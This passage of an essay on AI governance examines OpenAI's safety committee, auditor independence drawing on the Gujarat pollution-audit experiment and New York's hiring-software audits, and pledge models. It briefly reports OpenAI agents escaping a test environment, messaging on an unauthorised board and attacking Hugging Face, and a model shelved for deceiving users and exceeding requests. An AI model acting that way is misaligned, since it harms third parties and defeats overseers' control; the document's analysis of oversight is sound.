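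A year later these powers became part of an agreement with two state governments. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also sets a public purpose, controlled by a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have tried to stop this, but they agreed not to object in return for promises. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the foundation and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety matters, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not stockholders' interests. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

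The committee is therefore a voluntary body backed by a binding agreement. California never required AI developers in general to have such a committee, but the state can ask a judge to enforce OpenAI's agreement. The agreement sets no fine for a breach, and the foundation must give notice of material changes to the committee's authority but doesn't need permission to make them. A separate contract sets out the committee's right to approve the company's safety decisions. OpenAI must give that contract to the attorney general but has not published it, so the public doesn't know exactly which decisions need approval.

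### Has anyone stopped a launch?

Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had "formally requested a delay" twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by groups that called the restructuring a major loss for the public, reports this testimony and rates OpenAI as compliant with the promise that the committee can halt releases. This is stronger evidence than a company's own praise of its committee, since Kolter spoke under oath and the groups had reason to look for a failure. But nobody has said which models he meant, how long they were delayed or what changed. The lack of resistance may mean that the committee has real authority, or that it asks only for delays that managers can easily accept.

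OpenAI has slowed or cancelled other launches without publicly crediting the committee. In August 2026 it paused some work on its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities, and a White House official said the company had volunteered the news, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In September it limited Astra's release, and on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Jain said in a statement that the new model was too willing to deceive and went beyond what users asked without checking back, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

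That decision came two months after the company reportedly broke up the Preparedness team, so safety staff spread across other teams can evidently still help stop a launch. The Hugging Face attack and the federal inquiry that began that summer had also given OpenAI much more to lose from a bad release. Its managers will sometimes give up a launch, but the episode doesn't show that reviewers could have forced them to.

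A model can also bypass internal reviewers without their knowledge. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the legal department had cleared a model to skip review by an internal safety board. When lawyers asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Murati now runs a competing company. If her account is right, the power to block a model does little when an executive can decide which models the reviewers see.

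A power over releases would also not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's models escaped during testing. The committee's remit covers model development as well as release, so it could have asked about the test environment. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did, or whether anyone told the committee about earlier escapes. According to Not For Private Gain, agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board since 12 May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The company gave the committee oversight of the review that followed.

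### Four things that give reviewers power

| Body | Could block | Members and money outside management's control | Published its views | Law or public agreement behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | Nothing | No | Never met | None |
| DeepMind's board | Any future AGI, reportedly | Unknown | No | None |
| Axon's board | Nothing | No | Yes | None |
| Company safety teams | Nothing, as far as is known | No | With the company's approval | None |
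| Meta's Oversight Board | Decisions on single posts | Partly, through a trust | Yes | None for its rulings |
| Anthropic's trust | No launch directly, but it elects most directors | Yes | Rarely | Company charter |
| OpenAI's committee | A release | Partly | No | Agreements with two attorneys general |

Only the bodies in the last three rows have any formal power over their companies, and they are also the only ones that survive. We can't conclude that this power is why they survived, because they are relatively young and a company may give more power to a board it already means to keep. But the other cases show that a body without such power is easy to remove. Google did it with one announcement, and OpenAI did it by reassigning seven people.

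Control over appointments and money is harder to secure than a written agreement suggests. California's memorandum obliges OpenAI's company to give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, for free. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. This would be a strong term if the two boards had different members, but when Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Largely the same people would therefore be requesting the resources and deciding whether to refuse them. It also found no public sign of dedicated staff to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors.

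OpenAI has since improved on this. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and the committee, and he will attend the company's board only as a non-voting observer. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state had given OpenAI one year, until late October 2026, to have at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, who do not sit on the company's board. This dated promise to a public authority led to an appointment that the company had not made in the previous ten months, though OpenAI may have been looking for a candidate all along.

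A right to publish matters because companies rarely announce that their reviewers objected. Axon's ethics board members could embarrass the company because they were free to explain why they left. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in 2025 whether his committee had ever halted a release, he declined to answer. The public learned of the two delays only because Musk sued.

The law can also refer to a review body without creating it. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe the internal governance that will ensure the company follows it. If the framework says that a named safety board must approve each model before release, an executive who bypasses the board breaks the framework, and so the law. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework makes an internal Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a danger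 threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, but the company's SB 53 document omits this role. Bypassing the group would therefore probably not breach the SB 53 document.

### When a board's warning becomes evidence

Reviewers who can't stop a launch may still affect what happens afterwards in court, because many legal duties depend on what a company knew. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement about catastrophic risk if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A company would struggle to show good faith if its own safety board had already told it in writing that the statement was wrong. Colorado's attorney general may skip the 60-day cure period for a knowing violation, and a board's minutes could help prove that the company knew.

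Courts have long used internal safety work in this way. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages against Ford over the Pinto's fuel tank. Ford's crash tests had revealed the danger, and the court relied on evidence that managers knew about it and about cheap ways to reduce it.

A company might respond by making sure that nobody writes the warning down. In the 2024 search monopoly case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that he was taken aback by "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". Google had trained employees to copy lawyers into sensitive emails and had let chat messages delete themselves. The case concerned competition, not safety, and the judge imposed no sanctions, but a lawyer could easily recommend the same practices for a safety board.

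Judges and companies have disagreed about how much confidentiality matters. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman asked for the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The company argued that its staff would stop speaking frankly if opponents could read them. The federal appeals court ordered disclosure, reasoning that companies have plenty of other reasons to review their own safety and would continue. Congress accepted a similar argument for health care in a 2005 law, which makes the reports that doctors and hospitals prepare for registered patient safety organisations confidential but leaves patients' medical records available to courts. Legislators could similarly protect an AI safety board's discussions and keep the test results available to courts, although prosecutors would lose some of the best evidence of what executives knew.

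Directors take a risk if they avoid warnings altogether. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for hearing about food safety, even though managers had received warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. The case concerned duties to the company and its shareholders, so it doesn't let the public sue, but it gives directors a personal reason to want warnings to reach them.

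California has gone further for safety staff. SB 53 requires large developers to let employees who handle the most serious risks report dangers anonymously through an internal channel. Developers must share those reports with officers and directors at least every quarter, which makes it hard for directors to claim they didn't know. The protection covers only employees, so outside advisers like those on Axon's board would not qualify.

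No study has measured whether AI companies write fewer warnings when they expect prosecutors to read them. OpenAI's record of 27 June shows why they might. California could cite it as proof that staff had seen the agents misbehaving weeks before the company disclosed the attack. OpenAI could cite the same record to show that its staff had considered the danger and honestly misjudged it. If the law or the company's legal framework requires reviewers to record a decision before each release, keeping no record is no longer safer, because that would itself be a violation.

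## Check whether outside auditors would report a fault

Outside auditors should find it easier to report bad news than a company's own safety staff, because they don't answer to its managers. But the company usually chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. An auditor may lose the client by reporting a serious fault, but loses nothing by overlooking it unless someone else finds it.

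When companies choose and pay their auditors, the results can be distorted even if nobody offers a bribe. A company can talk to several audit firms and hire the one that seems easiest to please, and a firm that skips tests can charge less than one that does them all. Reputation gives auditors a reason to be honest, because customers will ignore reports from a firm they know approves everybody. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how honest auditors were under these pressures and what changed when factories could no longer choose or pay them.

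### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to have a yearly audit. Each plant hires a certified audit firm, which visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and sends its report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports.

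Prices suggested that something was wrong. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although doing the work properly at a textile plant, the commonest type, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, left 240 under the existing rules, and randomly chose the other 233 for a reform with four parts:

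1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

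Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old rules, where auditors did not expect it. This let Duflo and colleagues compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' findings in both groups.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit when the colleges measured | 56% | 62% |
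| Gap, or false reports of compliance | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform removed about 80% of the false reports. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings for soot and dust fell just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. An auditor who invents a result has reason to pick a figure that passes without looking too good. Some invention probably continued after the reform, since 39% of the auditors' readings were still in that range, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

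Several audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more pollution at the reformed plants, so the improvement didn't depend on the reform attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 points, which could be chance. More accurate reports changed a plant's conduct when the plant expected a serious penalty, which explains this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a reading was slightly above it.

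Because the researchers made several changes at once, they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but they didn't randomize it separately. The study lasted two years, and the colleges might have colluded with the auditors over a longer period. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. The reform also did nothing for plants that submitted no audit. About 30% of plants in each group failed to submit one in the first year, although they could legally be closed for it, and the researchers suspect that these included especially dirty plants under the old system.

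### New York City's audits of hiring software

Gujarat's audits were often false even though they were compulsory. New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, under Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, though discrimination law still applies.

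Few employers published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every public audit up to November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a public audit, although more than 98% used hiring software, according to an industry report.

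A missing audit doesn't prove a breach. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), New York City's law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human decision. An employer can say that a recruiter makes the final choice and conclude it needs no audit. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that other employers stopped using the tools. Wright and colleagues therefore call the missing audits "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell an employer that breaks the law from one it doesn't cover. They also found that nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results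 may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the first two years of New York City's enforcement of its hiring software law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline never reached the department. Cunningham and Witt (2026) write in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department also made too little use of the city's technology office, which could have advised on whether a tool fell under the law.

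The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or more than half a million dollars for a violation that lasts a year, but a company has little reason to fear it if nobody checks. Complaints are a poor way to find violations, since applicants seldom know that software rejected them.

The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and ask some employers to demonstrate their tools. It also has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement across the department's work, which need not mean more checks of hiring software. The City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) separately orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Connecticut's law,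 which draws on New York's approach and starts in October 2027, requires notices from employers but not bias audits. Cunningham and Witt note that Connecticut courts may consider an employer's testing for bias in discrimination lawsuits.

Both cases show that compulsory audits can still be compliance theatre. In Gujarat most plants submitted reports, many of them false, while in New York most employers published none. Nobody regularly checked the audits in either place until outsiders looked. A critic who objects to an audit only because it is voluntary would therefore miss the faults that also made these compulsory audits unreliable. But the Gujarat reform reduced pollution because the regulator could close plants, a penalty that voluntary audits lack.

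### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an outside certifier examined how a company manages AI and found that its procedures met the standard. The certifier reads policies, interviews staff and samples records. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter check every year. International rules for certifiers prohibit a firm from certifying a management system it designed.

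The certificate covers only the part of the company named in its scope, and the company proposes that scope. A developer might certify the management of its business chatbot and leave out the environments where it tests unreleased models. OpenAI's models escaped from such an environment before they attacked Hugging Face. A customer who sees the certificate on a website may assume it covers everything the company does.

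Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate, and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft have obtained it for some of their AI services. The standard covers management, not the safety of any model, so Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause did not contradict its certificate.

The company chooses and pays its certifier, as the plants did with their auditors under Gujarat's old system. Accreditation bodies give some protection by checking that certifiers are competent and sometimes watching them work. This differs from the colleges' check in Gujarat, where a second team repeated the measurement and could show that the first result was false.

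### Who will audit the companies in the September accord

The six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, but the accord does not set a standard for the audits. Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, a firm that assesses cybersecurity and AI controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is auditing, or agree to a scope that leaves out the largest risks.

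Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also wants rules. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), he argues that a credible market protects both the public and careful auditors from rivals who do less work for less money. Both executives' firms sell such audits, and strict qualifications would keep out new competitors and probably send more business to established firms like theirs. Sullivan's worry about undercutting is still reasonable, because Gujarat's auditors did sell reports for less than an honest audit cost.

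Desai proposes minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of audit quality. The reviews could work like the colleges' repeat measurements if the reviewers redo some of the tests and don't just read the paperwork. But all four would still let the developer choose and pay its auditor, which suits the audit firms. Disclosure may help customers decide how far to trust a report, but the auditor would still want next year's contract.

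Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. On this view, qualified auditors would not be enough, because even a thorough auditor can answer only the questions in the contract.

The accord lets the company keep the auditor's findings private, and a comparison with Gujarat shows how much else it leaves to the developer.

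| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed system | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who sets the fee | The plant and the auditor | The researchers | The developer and the auditor |
| Who checks the auditor's work | The regulator, rarely | Colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody named |
| Who receives the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | A committee of the developer's board |
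| What can follow a bad report | A fine, closure or loss of electricity | The same | Whatever the developer decides |

On all five points, the accord gives the public no more protection than the system that produced 29 points of false compliance. But the AI auditors won't necessarily lie as often. A factory owner in Surat paid for a document that almost nobody would read, while journalists, investors and state prosecutors will want to read the AI audits. An audit firm that approved a model just before a disaster could lose far more than one client. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have more to lose from a bad reputation when a few large firms dominate a market. But they say recent American history, including the example of credit rating agencies, shows that this isn't enough without a regulator.

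The small number of AI developers also weakens the auditor's position. An auditor with 200 factories as clients can carry on after losing one, but if it specialises in frontier models and there are only six developers, losing one removes a large part of its market. Developers also control access to the models, so an auditor who annoys them may struggle to do the work at all.

Repeating an AI auditor's tests is harder than remeasuring a chimney's smoke ten days later. The company would have to keep the same version of the model available, and a second team would need the same access and instructions. Even then, a model may answer the same question differently each time, so only large differences between the two teams' results would be informative. Frequent testing is at least commercially possible. Desai points to a new service from the American accountants' professional body and the certification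 company AIUC that retests AI agents every quarter.

### Who volunteers to be checked

Even a good auditor can report faults only in companies that let the auditor in. In *License to Cheat*, Gino, Krupka and Weber (2012) ran a laboratory experiment on who accepts a check when it is optional. Participants did a simple task and earned money based on whether they outscored another participant. In one group the experimenters verified every score, and in another they verified none, so people could claim any score. In the voluntary groups, each person decided before starting whether to have their score verified.

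The voluntary groups cheated more than either of the other groups, even though a significant proportion of them accepted verification. If the choice itself had no effect, they should have cheated only about as much as the unverified group, because anyone who wanted to cheat could refuse verification. Gino and colleagues say the extra cheating happened because people likely to do badly at the task tended to refuse, and because refusing seemed to make people feel freer to cheat. When other participants could see the choice, more people accepted verification and cheating fell.

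This result needs more caution than the others because Harvard concluded in 2023 that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, and later revoked her tenure. She denies wrongdoing. The experiment also tested individuals playing for small sums, and its verification always worked, unlike any real audit. A judge shouldn't put much weight on the idea that a refusal gives people licence to cheat, because it relies mainly on this experiment.

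The evidence that weak performers avoid checks is stronger, because it also comes from real factories. Plants that were always breaking clean air rules seldom applied for ISO 14001, and in Gujarat some of the dirtiest seem to have submitted no audit. An AI company could likewise submit its best-controlled model and leave out the one that worries its engineers. A reviewer who sees only volunteers shouldn't use their results to estimate how safe the whole industry is.

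Refusing an audit is not evidence of cheating, because a small developer may be unable to afford one and a large one may consider the auditor's security inadequate. But publishing a list of which companies accepted or refused would cost almost nothing, and the laboratory result suggests that people accept more checks when others can see their choice.

### Signs of theatre that an outsider can check

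Even six clean audits may reveal little about whether auditors would report a fault. Suppose that a quarter of developers have a serious fault at any time and that an honest auditor would always find it. The chance that six audits would all be clean is about 18%. The chance for 18 audits over three years is about 0.6%, so if all 18 were clean, either faults are probably rarer than assumed or the auditors are missing them. When audits report numbers, an outsider can also check whether results cluster just inside a limit, as they did in Gujarat. Reports may be clean because companies fix faults before the final version, but then the auditor should be able to say how many they fixed.

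When the client sets the scope of an audit, the report should name the model versions the auditor tested, the tests it ran and anything it asked to see but couldn't. If the report says only that the auditor reviewed "controls", a reader can't tell whether those controls cover models in training or in use inside the company. A narrow scope may be sensible for a first audit, but it's more worrying if it stays narrow after an incident in the part the audit left out.

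A company that names its auditor but keeps the report private is asking the public to trust both of them. The complete report may have to stay secret because some details would help attackers, but the auditor can still publish how many faults it found, how serious they were and whether the company disputed any. A summary written by the company is weaker evidence, because the company can leave out unfavorable findings.

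One warning sign is that nobody acts on the audits. Gujarat's regulator barely looked at the audits it received, and factory owners went to court to end the scheme partly because the regulator didn't act on them. An outsider can check whether a regulator, board or customer has ever changed a decision because of an audit, and can compare one year's report with the next. If the second lists the faults in the first and says which ones the company has fixed, somebody is probably reading the reports.

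## Write terms that make the review add to the duty

Much of the damage that voluntary review can do to a law comes from badly written or missing terms. The September accord, for example, doesn't require auditors to tell the government anything. The six sample clauses below can prevent some of this damage, but each one gives companies another reason not to join.

| Clause | Sample wording | Failure it guards against |
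|---|---|---|
| No legal credit | Taking part in this scheme does not satisfy any legal duty or reduce any penalty. | Regulatory substitution |
| Reports to the regulator | The auditor sends its full report to the regulator on the day the developer receives it. | Compliance theatre |
| Independent choice and pay | The regulator assigns the auditor and pays it from a fund to which all developers contribute. | Lenient audits |
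| Notice before weakening | A developer publishes any weakening of its framework, with reasons, 60 days before it takes effect. | Withdrawal of a promise when it becomes inconvenient |
| Protection for staff | No developer may punish an employee, contractor or auditor for reporting a suspected breach to the regulator. | Breaches that reviewers never see |
| End date | This scheme ends on 31 December 2028 unless the legislature has made it compulsory. | Crowding out |

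### The review never counts as compliance

In the hypothetical example of a $10 million fine, getting a certificate became cheaper than complying once it cut the fine by more than 40%. Under this clause, a certificate doesn't reduce the fine at all. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a similar rule in legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability."

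The drawback is that a company which pays for an honest audit gets no credit for it in court. A milder version would let a judge consider the audit along with other evidence of reasonable care. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law rejects "blanket" safe harbours, but Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that it doesn't specify whether compliance would be a safe harbour or only evidence of care. If drafters leave that open, the courts will have to decide.

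The clause should also protect other governments' laws. OpenAI proposed that Congress adopt the main duties in the state laws and then override those laws. Khan warns that Congress could override the state laws before the federal tests exist, leaving neither system working. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed. That would burden developers with different rules in different states, though California and New York already have very similar laws.

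### Findings go to the regulator

In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that outside testers can change companies' behaviour only if they have a way to tell people outside the company about failed checks and companies have a duty to fix the faults. Otherwise, she said, testing could become "a checkbox exercise".

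Some findings would help attackers if they became public. Khan suggests that developers publish redacted versions of their own safety reports and file the complete ones confidentially with the regulator, whose staff can check what is missing. This would work for audits too.

The greater drawback is that a company may show an auditor less if any finding could lead to prosecution. The law could offset this by reducing the penalty for a fault that the company reports and fixes within a set time, which would reward the repair rather than the decision to take part. The clause also achieves little if the regulator barely looks at the reports, as in Gujarat.

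### Auditors are assigned or paid from a pool

Random assignment and central payment were part of the reform that removed most of the false reports in Gujarat. Khan names rotation and independent selection as the standard remedies for AI audits too. With only three qualified firms, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of drawing the most lenient one in any year, so the clause should also bar a firm from auditing the same developer twice in a row.

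Qualified auditors are hard to find. Khan argues that the pool barely exists and that, with only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves. That might be faster, and auditors would no longer depend on their clients. But the government would have to hire people from the developers, whose salaries it struggles to match, and some would later want to return. Khan therefore wants rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before such moves. A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, implies about $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing centre. Khan expects the budget to limit hiring more than computing.

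Independent auditors also need independent tests. Khan argues that if developers write the benchmarks that define a dangerous model, they in effect write the law, even when someone else applies it.

### A framework can't be loosened without notice and reasons

Under SB 53, the public may learn of a weaker promise up to 30 days after a company starts relying on it. Advance notice gives officials and customers time to object. It also stops a company from relaxing a rule in the same week it wants to release a model that would break that rule.

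Companies sometimes need to change a framework quickly, such as when a test proves faulty. The clause should therefore apply only to changes that weaken protection, with an exception for emergency changes that the regulator approves. People will still argue about what counts as weakening, since a company that replaces a promise to pause with a promise to publish more reports may call the change an improvement. A workable rule is to treat removing any commitment or raising any risk threshold as weakening.

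Advance notice wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, but it would have given legislators time to consider whether the law should require a pause. But a notice clause, like SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework, also gives companies a reason to promise less at the start.

### Staff who report breaches are protected

Employees can tell a regulator if a company kept a model or an incident out of an audit. Khan thinks whistleblower protection is among the easiest provisions to legislate, because Congress can copy SB 53 and existing financial fraud laws.

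The drafter still has to choose which reports the law protects, who may receive them and where a punished employee can complain. Khan also recommends burden-shifting, which means that once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Vague terms weaken these protections because an employee can't know before speaking whether the law applies if, for example, nobody has defined "severe risk".

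A voluntary scheme can go beyond the law by also protecting contractors and auditors who make reports. The drawback is that some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and some will contain trade secrets. Sending them to a regulator instead of the press limits the harm.

### The scheme expires or becomes mandatory

An end date makes it harder for legislators to treat a voluntary scheme as a permanent solution. A voluntary agreement can't become law on its own, so either the legislature must set the date in a statute or the companies must agree that their scheme will lapse and that they will support a compulsory version.

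Starting a duty only when the means to meet it are ready, such as reliable tests, avoids imposing a duty nobody can meet. But it also rewards anyone who can slow that work down, as did the European Commission's first proposal for delaying the high-risk duties. A fixed date doesn't create that incentive.

The drafter must also decide what happens if the government misses a deadline. Under OpenAI's proposal, the federal centre would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if the evaluation ran late. If the centre can finish four evaluations in a quarter and developers submit six models, developers could release two without an evaluation. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission to release.

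### A model of pledges that carry penalties

Whether anyone would join a scheme with such terms depends partly on competition. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this competition using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the model, two developers race through about 100 steps of work towards a large prize. At each step a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. A developer that skips them may have a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

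Suppose the prize is 10,000, and skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but brings a 50% chance of disaster. If we ignore small earnings along the way, the average gain per step is as follows.

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes precautions | 50 | 0 |
| Developer skips them | 75 | 37.5 |

A developer earns more by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does. But each earns 37.5 if both skip them, compared with 50 if both take them. Under Han and colleagues' formulas, individual and shared interests conflict in this way at this speed advantage when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range both developers do better by racing, and above it they take precautions without any rule.

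Han and colleagues then let each developer pledge to take precautions. The pledge takes effect only if both developers agree. If a developer breaks the pledge, its rival or an outside institution slows that developer down as a penalty. A developer that refuses to pledge faces no penalty. The researchers used a computer to analyse which behaviour would spread in a population of 100 players who tend to copy whichever strategies earn most.

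In the conflict range, pledges with penalties produced more safety than penalties alone, especially when punishers lost a lot by punishing. The example helps explain why. If a developer refuses the pledge, its rival also stops taking precautions, so the refuser earns 37.5 instead of the 50 that two honest members earn. The penalty cuts a cheating member's speed from 1.5 times normal to half of normal, so it loses to a rival that kept its word. Without the penalty, the cheater would earn 75 and its honest partner nothing, so careful developers would have good reason not to join.

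Punishment by rivals works less well. If the punisher loses as much speed as the cheat, it falls from normal speed to a standstill while the cheat, which was going faster, keeps moving. Han and colleagues found that cheating could survive in this case. An outside institution doesn't slow itself down by punishing.

Several assumptions limit how well the model applies to real AI companies. A developer loses its winnings in a disaster, but the model counts no harm to anyone else. At a 20% risk, two racing developers earn 60 each instead of 50, and Han and colleagues count this as the better social outcome. Including deaths or damage outside the companies could reverse that result, so the model only weakly supports leaving refusers alone when a disaster would harm the public. It also has only two racers, and Han and colleagues leave pledges among larger groups to later work. The model assumes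 that a member that cheats is always penalized, whereas OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents had done. It also keeps developers in the scheme through the threat that careful companies will turn careless when a rival refuses, although Han and colleagues report similar safety results in a version where they stay careful.

### Would strict terms drive volunteers away?

Companies seem to prefer loose terms. A developer that expects an auditor to find a breach won't accept one who reports to the regulator. If the strictest terms keep every company from joining, the scheme protects nobody.

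Han and colleagues' model suggests one reply, that a penalty can attract careful companies because it stops rivals from taking advantage of them. There is also some evidence that companies will accept demanding reviews. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access, and according to Rubio-Licht, OpenAI backs a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require evaluators inside every frontier developer. OpenAI's support is weaker evidence than Anthropic's action, because a company may accept a rule that binds its rivals too and still refuse to accept such reviews before they do.

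Losing some members may also do little harm. A demanding scheme with three members may protect the public better than an easy one with six, because its reviews find more problems and, if the packaging experiments are a guide, it reduces support for a law less.

Governments can reward members without weakening the law, for example by buying AI only from companies that accept the review. This works best on companies that want government contracts, and an official could use it to favour friends unless the conditions are public.

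The objection is strongest when nobody yet knows how to test for a risk. Khan notes that loss of control has no agreed measurement, so a strict pass mark would be arbitrary. Easy terms for a year might persuade developers to share the models that government needs to develop its tests. The end date is then the most important clause, because it keeps the easy terms from becoming permanent.

### Hassabis's standards body

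Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the United States create a standards body like FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, is funded by members' fees and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. US brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, so expulsion can end a broker's business. But compulsory membership doesn't guarantee good supervision. Bernard Madoff's firm was a member, and FINRA's own review in 2009 found that its examiners had come across facts they should have investigated.

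Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a body that would test frontier models. Developers would at first share models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. The body would eventually write tests that developers can't see in advance. Once its methods proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass its tests before deployment in the US market.

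*Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* (Peers) lists Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who praised the idea. Its weak point is that Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests are good enough to make passing compulsory, or by when. Until someone decides, the standards body would lack the compulsory membership that gives FINRA its power. A statute could fix this by naming an official to decide and setting a date after which passing becomes compulsory even without a decision.

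### Amodei's legislative outline

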